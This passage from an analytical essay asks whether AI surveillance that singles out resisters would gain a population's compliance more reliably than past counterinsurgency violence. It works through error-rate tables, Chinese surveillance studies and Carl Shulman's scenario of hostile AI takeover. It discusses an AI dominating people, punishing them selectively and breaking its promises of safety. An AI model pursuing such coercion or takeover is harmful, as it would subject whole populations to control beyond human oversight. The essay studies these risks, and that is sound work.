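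Ritter and colleagues conclude that explaining why backlash occurred requires a change in repression that affects only one of the four channels at a time. In Vietnam, the rounding of hamlet scores caused nearly random differences in bombing, so Dell and Querubin could estimate with some confidence how the bombing affected a hamlet. But the extra bombs could anger people, help the Viet Cong recruit and show that the government could not protect civilians, all at the same time, so they had to rely mostly on interviews and other qualitative evidence to explain why the bombing had those effects.

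## Whether an AI that can target individuals would gain compliance more reliably

Many of the armies in these wars harmed bystanders partly because they did not know who their enemies were. American planners targeted Vietnamese hamlets by letter grade, and Russian gunners fired into Chechen villages without knowing who was there. An AI that could read messages, recognise faces and notice unusual behaviour among millions of people might supply the information they lacked. If it punished only those who resisted, neutral people would be safe from it without insurgents' protection, and fewer families would have an innocent relative to avenge. On this hypothesis, such an AI, or a government using one, would gain compliance more reliably than past armed actors have.

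In research on civil war, Zhukov describes violence as a substitute for information and notes that a side with complete information about civilians' choices should punish no neutral people. His basic model assumes that intelligence improves too slowly to make a side more selective in the short term, because recruiting informers takes time and money. An AI might remove that limit.

Nobody seems to have argued the whole hypothesis directly. The nearest published version comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman was describing how hostile AI systems might take over when Patel objected that the Viet Cong and the Taliban had beaten a far better-armed opponent. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but, under their ethical and legal limits, could not easily suppress local violence.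 He thinks AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at suppressing it, because it would have the capacity to watch every person. He also suggests that an AI could use power "selectively in a way that advantaged surrender to it relative to resistance", and that human rulers could misuse the same abilities.

In Shulman's scenario, the government has already surrendered and the AI dominates militarily. Kalyvas would expect a perpetrator with that much territorial control to obtain information and compliance anyway, so the scenario does not isolate the effect of better identification. The United States had drone surveillance over Pakistan but did not control the territory, and militants there could still kill people they suspected of informing.

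Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power, because AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Their argument is more about taking power than about making a population obey. But it also bears on obedience, because punishing thousands of people has so far required many others to find and arrest them, some of whom refuse.

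### Catching 90 percent of resisters

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI watches 100,000 people, of whom 1 percent resist. It flags 90 percent of the resisters and 5 percent of everyone else, and its operators punish everyone it flags. They punish 900 resisters and 4,950 other people, so only about 15 percent of those they punish had resisted.

That is 5.5 innocent people for every resister, slightly worse than the estimate for the Phoenix Program. But real Viet Cong agents could hide from Phoenix. Here a resister has a 90 percent chance of punishment and anyone else has a 5 percent chance, for a selectivity of 18, compared with 1 for shelling that hits everyone alike. A person deciding whether to resist has to consider the added danger, which in this case is 85 percentage points.

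The table varies the example. The last column is the difference between a resister's risk and a complier's.

| People who resist | Resisters flagged | Others flagged | Resisters punished | Others punished | Share of the punished who resisted | Danger added by resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 85 points |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 85 points |
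| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 85 points |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% | 90 points |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 18 | 99 | 15% | 2 points |

The share of punished people who are guilty depends heavily on how many people resist, but the danger of resisting does not. If the system frightens nearly everyone into giving up, almost all the people it punishes are innocent. So finding that most people on a list did nothing shows that the system is unjust, but not that it fails to deter. High selectivity alone is not enough to deter people. A system that catches 1.8 percent of resisters and 0.1 percent of others also has a selectivity of 18, but a resister will almost certainly escape punishment.

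Anger may depend instead on the number of innocent people punished. If each of the 4,950 has four close relatives, nearly 20,000 people, a fifth of the population, have a grievance. If one in ten of them began to resist, the number of resisters would roughly triple. A mother whose son did nothing has little reason to care that the system also caught 900 guilty people. Whether she acts on her anger depends on the 85-point gap, and she may wait. Her neighbours may not be angry if they assume her son was guilty.

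The example covers only one round of punishment. Suppose the system reviews everyone monthly and its mistakes fall on different people each time. After a year it has punished 46 percent of the people who always complied, and almost every resister. Resisting then raises the risk of punishment by only 54 percentage points. After five years the difference is about 5 points, although resisters would still be punished much sooner. If the mistakes always fall on the same people, because some harmless habit of theirs resembles resistance, 95 percent of compliers stay safe. The other 5 percent are punished whether or not they comply, so for them the punishment is indiscriminate.

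### What governments did with better information

The hypothesis assumes that perpetrators harm bystanders only because they lack information. Syria gives a partial test, because the government's killing was more targeted where people had internet access. Gohdes expects online surveillance to help the government most in areas it did not fully control, where Kalyvas would expect few people to inform.

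Even in provinces with full access, only about one killing in four was targeted. The government may have lacked other information, or wanted to terrorise or expel the people there. Better software would not make a perpetrator with such aims selective. In Gaza, too, the number of bystanders the Israeli army was willing to kill mattered more than the error rate of Lavender's list.

According to the blog abuaardvark, Gohdes's later book, *Repression in the Digital Age*, extends the argument to Iran. When protests grow too large, a government may cut the network to stop people organising and keep news of its violence from spreading, but this also cuts off its own information. A perpetrator that depends on surveillance may therefore stop targeting selectively in a crisis, when neutral people most need assurance that they won't be targeted.

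China is a better place to study the effects of improved surveillance in peacetime. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that dictators do not know who their committed opponents are, because people hide such opinions. A dictator who cannot identify these opponents can spend money on welfare to keep milder critics from joining them. If surveillance reveals who they are, arresting them is cheaper than spending on welfare.

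Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Chinese government built in phases, so that some counties had it before others. The first phase connected population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Counties in about 40 prefectures that had finished this phase by 2005 then spent about 4 to 12 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than counties that had not, depending on the method of comparison. The second phase added street cameras in 660 counties between 2008 and 2012. These counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than others, nearly doubling the average of 0.13.

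Better information thus led the government to punish more people. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with the system. The shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security, so local officials were not just moving money from one budget to the other. Xu concludes that citizens of dictatorships are worse off when their government is better informed. A ruler who can single out opponents has less reason to treat everyone else well, so people who comply may be safe from arrest but still end up worse off.

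Xu's prisoner figures come from lists that human rights organisations compile, and cannot show whether the police had become more accurate. The effect also faded, and by 2017 counties with the cameras detained no more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Another possible explanation is that fewer people dissented because they were afraid. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships, which have no insurgents to shelter anyone, so the results provide little evidence about contested villages.

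Information about individuals also lets a government use punishments much milder than killing. Xu cites a study of Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004 and circulated their names through the bureaucracy. Their earnings fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. A ruler can easily impose such a penalty on millions of people, and punishing the wrong person leaves no death to avenge. But it also deters less, since a committed opponent may accept the loss of a job.

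### Whether people resisted less

Xu mainly measured what the government did with its information, while *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measured what citizens did. It combined Chinese police contracts for facial-recognition AI with a database of protests, demands and threats, mostly by quarter and by prefecture, the level of government above the county. Police bought more of this AI in the quarter after local unrest, so a simple comparison would have made AI appear to cause protest.

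Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local weather affected how likely a protest was in each prefecture. Weather favourable to protest produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had a lot of facial-recognition AI than in those whose police had little. Raising the amount of AI by one standard deviation cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, from almost nothing to about half. When police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was half or a little more.

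Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. This fits the idea that people are deterred by the chance that the police will identify them, not just by being filmed. AI bought by other government agencies also made no clear difference, which counts against the explanation that better-run prefectures buy more technology. But the estimates for police and non-police AI are imprecise enough that the gap between them could be due to chance.

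However, prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest than others in quarters with average weather. Police buy this equipment after protests, and protests tend to recur, so the equipment may not have caused the unrest. But this result means the study's clearest evidence of control comes from times when protest was especially likely.

The data do not show whether fear kept people at home or police broke up protests before they grew. They also do not show whether dissent moved somewhere less visible, and counts of insurgent attacks in Chechnya have the same problem. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, but they found that police departments hired fewer people after buying the software and gave a larger share of the new staff desk jobs. This is limited evidence that AI can reduce a ruler's dependence on human agents.

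*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that general-purpose language models now commonly have abilities that are already part of state surveillance systems, such as sorting texts and mapping social networks. Neither paper measures whether these capabilities make people more likely to obey.

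The opposition can also use cheap technology to organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) presents a model in which technology makes it easier for both sides to act. The government first tries to stop an opposition group from organising. If the government fails, the group challenges it for power.

A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Let r be the chance that the government stops the group from organising, and p the chance that the group wins if it does organise. Holding power is worth 1 to each side. Achieving r costs the government ar²/2, and achieving p costs the opposition bp²/2. Technology reduces a, b or both. The government does best with r = p/a, and the opposition with p = (1 − r)/b. In the table, a and b start at 2, and technology reduces them to 1.

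| What becomes cheaper | Government stops the group | Group wins if it organises | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Organising | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Repression | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 25% |

When organising becomes easier, the government responds to the stronger opposition by repressing more. When repression becomes easier, the opposition sees less point in organising and puts in less effort. Both changes increase repression, and the government is safer when both happen than when neither does. A technology that helped only the opposition would leave the government worse off, so Dragu and Lupu expect dictators to forbid it.

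Dragu and Lupu's model has one government and one opposition group, with no bystanders whom a mistaken arrest could anger, so it leaves out the main cause of backlash in the wars above. It does help explain what a fall in violence might mean. Preventive repression is mostly surveillance and censorship, whereas governments usually commit massacres after opponents have mobilised. They point out that a government may shoot no protesters because nobody is able to protest.

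### A promise nobody can enforce

Neutral people are safe only if the perpetrator keeps its word, and it may break its word even if it has accurate information about what people have done. Shulman told Patel that an AI might promise to treat people well, and that they would have difficulty telling whether the promise was true. He compared such an AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec empire mostly with local allies and then gradually subjugated those allies too.

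Xu describes the same problem in dictatorships. A ruler can promise an opponent rewards and withdraw them once the danger of protest has passed, and the opponent can take the rewards and protest later. Partly for this reason, Xu expects rulers to imprison committed opponents instead of buying them off.

In the error-rate example, let q be the chance people assign to the AI or its operators eventually turning on everyone, including those who obeyed, and suppose that this would be as bad as the punishment for resisting. A complier's risk is then 5 percent plus q times the other 95 percent, and a resister's risk is 90 percent plus q times the other 10 percent. Resisting therefore adds 85 × (1 − q) points of risk, instead of 85. If people think betrayal is 60 percent likely, it adds 34 points. At the same level of distrust, resisting a system that never made a mistake would add only 40 points,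 less than half as much as resisting the error-prone system adds when everyone trusts its operators.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that people usually give more weight to a harm today than to one years away, so they may obey an AI even if they expect it to betray them later. Shulman made a similar point about governments, which might accept an uncertain promise rather than certain destruction. An AI could also offer benefits that people can check immediately. And it would have a reason to protect its reputation, because it would deal with millions of people who could each see whether it had spared those who complied earlier.

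An AI has reason to spare people who comply only as long as it needs their compliance. The conquistadors needed their allies until the empire fell. Human rulers need soldiers, taxpayers and workers for as long as they rule, and courts or rivals can sometimes hold them to their promises. Before punitive house demolitions, for example, the army had to get the approval of Israel's Supreme Court. If machines could do all the work, an AI would not need any of these people, and its past restraint would be poor evidence of how it would then behave.

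Secrecy makes it even harder to assure people that they will be safe if they comply. People can avoid punishment only if they know which acts bring it. Zhukov writes that a side's power to coerce depends on showing that it can tell compliance from non-compliance, and on punishing promptly and in proportion. But Xu argues that rulers have an incentive to conceal most repression and leave people unsure who will be targeted, because people who know they are in danger hide their opinions better. Rulers may still publicise a few cases as a warning.

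When software scores people by combining many small traits, as Lavender did, it may be impossible for anyone to say why a particular person was targeted. If neither the victims nor their neighbours know what act led to a punishment, the neighbours may conclude that it could happen to anyone, and selective violence will then affect them much as indiscriminate violence would. An AI could perhaps explain every decision to everyone concerned, but resisters could then learn from the explanations how it had found them.

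### Resentment of accurate punishment

People may be angry even when the perpetrator makes no mistakes. The duty of revenge in Chechnya came from kinship, and a family could owe revenge for a brother who really had been an insurgent. In the error-rate example, the 900 guilty people also have relatives. Drone strikes in Yemen that killed only militants still led people to flee, because they could not tell whom the aircraft was watching.

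Compliance may depend as much on who does the punishing as on who is punished. Pashtun villagers forgave the Taliban for harm that they resented when foreign troops caused it. People might resent an AI more than any army because it seems more foreign, or they might find a machine harder to hate than an occupying soldier. Nobody seems to have tested this with people an AI has punished.

Some evidence suggests that people resent digital surveillance less than one might expect. In a talk announced in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital and in-person surveillance both deterred Chinese citizens from taking part in politics. He drew on experiments, a national survey and a comparison using a deadly explosion in Tianjin in 2015. He argued that digital surveillance could spread quickly without much resistance because it is unintrusive. Someone who learns that a neighbour has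 informed on her may lose trust in everyone around her, but being watched by a camera doesn't involve betrayal by someone she knows.

But people who tolerate a camera may not tolerate every use of it. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments in China that asked over 2,000 people about four increasingly intrusive measures, beginning with cameras in public places. Chen and Zhan varied what people learned about the state's aims, and argue that people weigh each measure's benefits against its risks. The respondents were judging a system that punishes very few of them. If it punished 5 percent of innocent people, the balance would look quite different. People in a dictatorship may also be reluctant to criticise its surveillance in a survey, though comparing randomly assigned groups reduces that problem.

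### Opposition that people keep to themselves

Even a system that deters nearly everyone may leave their opinions unchanged. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models a person who chooses how openly to dissent, given the surveillance and the likely punishment. If the surveillance is perfect, whether the person defies the authorities depends on their boldness, and no longer on how much dissent they want to express. Two equally bold people may therefore both stay silent, even if one has a mild complaint and the other wants to overthrow the government, and the authorities cannot tell them apart by their silence.

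If the surveillance is imperfect and punishments fit the offence, people still commit minor infractions, which the authorities are less likely to notice and will punish only lightly. The paper also describes a case in which nobody needed to be punished. When news reports revealed in June 2013 that the American National Security Agency was monitoring online communications, visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately. Some of the readers who stayed away presumably had nothing to hide, so surveillance can change the behaviour of people it was never meant to deter.

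These effects can wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another. Over time they get used to the monitoring, reassess how likely they are to suffer for breaking a rule, and comply less. People would have less reason to lower their estimate of the risk if a perpetrator really did catch 90 percent of resisters. But when almost nobody resists, people rarely see a resister punished. They mostly see innocent people punished, and may learn from this that obedience does not protect them.

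An AI might uncover hidden opinions by observing what people do in private. People would then have to hide more, as some perhaps did in Xu's counties, where the extra arrests eventually stopped. People who have learned to say nothing also make poor informers, but a sufficiently capable AI would not need informers.

The difference between compliance and loyalty matters if the threat may one day end. Ukraine's starved districts stopped obeying when Moscow could no longer punish them. An AI that did not depend on police officers or ageing leaders might keep up its threat much longer, and hidden opponents would have no chance to act while it did. But its control would still depend on machines that people might damage or switch off, and on its operators, if it had any, staying united. Many of the people it had frightened into obedience would be waiting for the machines to fail or the operators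 to split.
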